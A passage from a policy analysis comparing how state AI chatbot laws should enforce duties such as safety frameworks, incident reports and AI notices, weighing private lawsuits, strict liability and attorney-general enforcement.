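The consumer groups are more selective about private suits than their critics suggest. Their model law lets users sue over notices and privacy but leaves enforcement of its monthly safety assessments to public officials. The South Carolina Small Business Chamber of Commerce, whose members might be easy targets for lawsuits, endorses it. EPIC (2026) has also criticized loose drafting by its own side, testifying that a Maryland chatbot bill needed significant amendments to be workable and constitutional, partly because it didn't define key terms well enough.

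Both camps agree that people injured by a chatbot should be able to sue. Goldberg and Hansen think existing law already lets them. EPIC wants to make these cases easier, and supports an Illinois bill that would treat chatbots as products and hold companies strictly liable for the harm the chatbots cause. In *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, Giella (2026) reports that a New Jersey bill based on the groups' model law would also impose strict liability, so a company could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

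Legislators have been more willing to allow private suits than Goldberg and Hansen expected. They wrote that state AI bills with a private right of action had failed, but California, Oregon and Washington have since enacted chatbot laws that include one. Nobody publicly testified against Oregon's bill, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026). The law firm nonetheless warns businesses that the law combines statutory damages with undefined terms. Several of the worst episodes in other fields began with that combination.

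### Choices for each duty

The comparison favors a different arrangement for each duty:

- Any resident could sue a developer that fails to publish a safety framework, list its changes or keep old versions online. The developer would get a short time to cure and pay a fixed charge for each month of delay. The court would cap lawyers' fees, since these cases need almost no investigation.
- Employees who reveal that a developer is ignoring its framework should share a penalty large enough to make up for a lost career. The attorney general would review each complaint under seal and could seek an urgent order. Judges would apply the version in force when the developer released the model, or when it began using the model internally.
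- Incident reports are best left to public officials, with rewards for inside tips and no right to cure. Outsiders usually hear of an incident too late for a lawsuit to get the report filed in time.
- An outsider could seek an order to publish a missing training-data summary, but no damages, and fees only if the developer ignored a warning. Proving that a summary is false would fall to insiders, data vendors and the attorney general.
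- The supplier of a chatbot should be responsible for its AI notice, and a state template should count as compliance. Small businesses would get one free cure. Damages would go only to people who can show that they took the chatbot or a deepfake for the real thing and suffered for it.
- Users harmed by a missing or broken safety protocol should keep their right to damages and fees. Approved nonprofit groups could also test chatbots and sue for repairs before anyone is hurt, using the published referral counts to decide which ones to test first.
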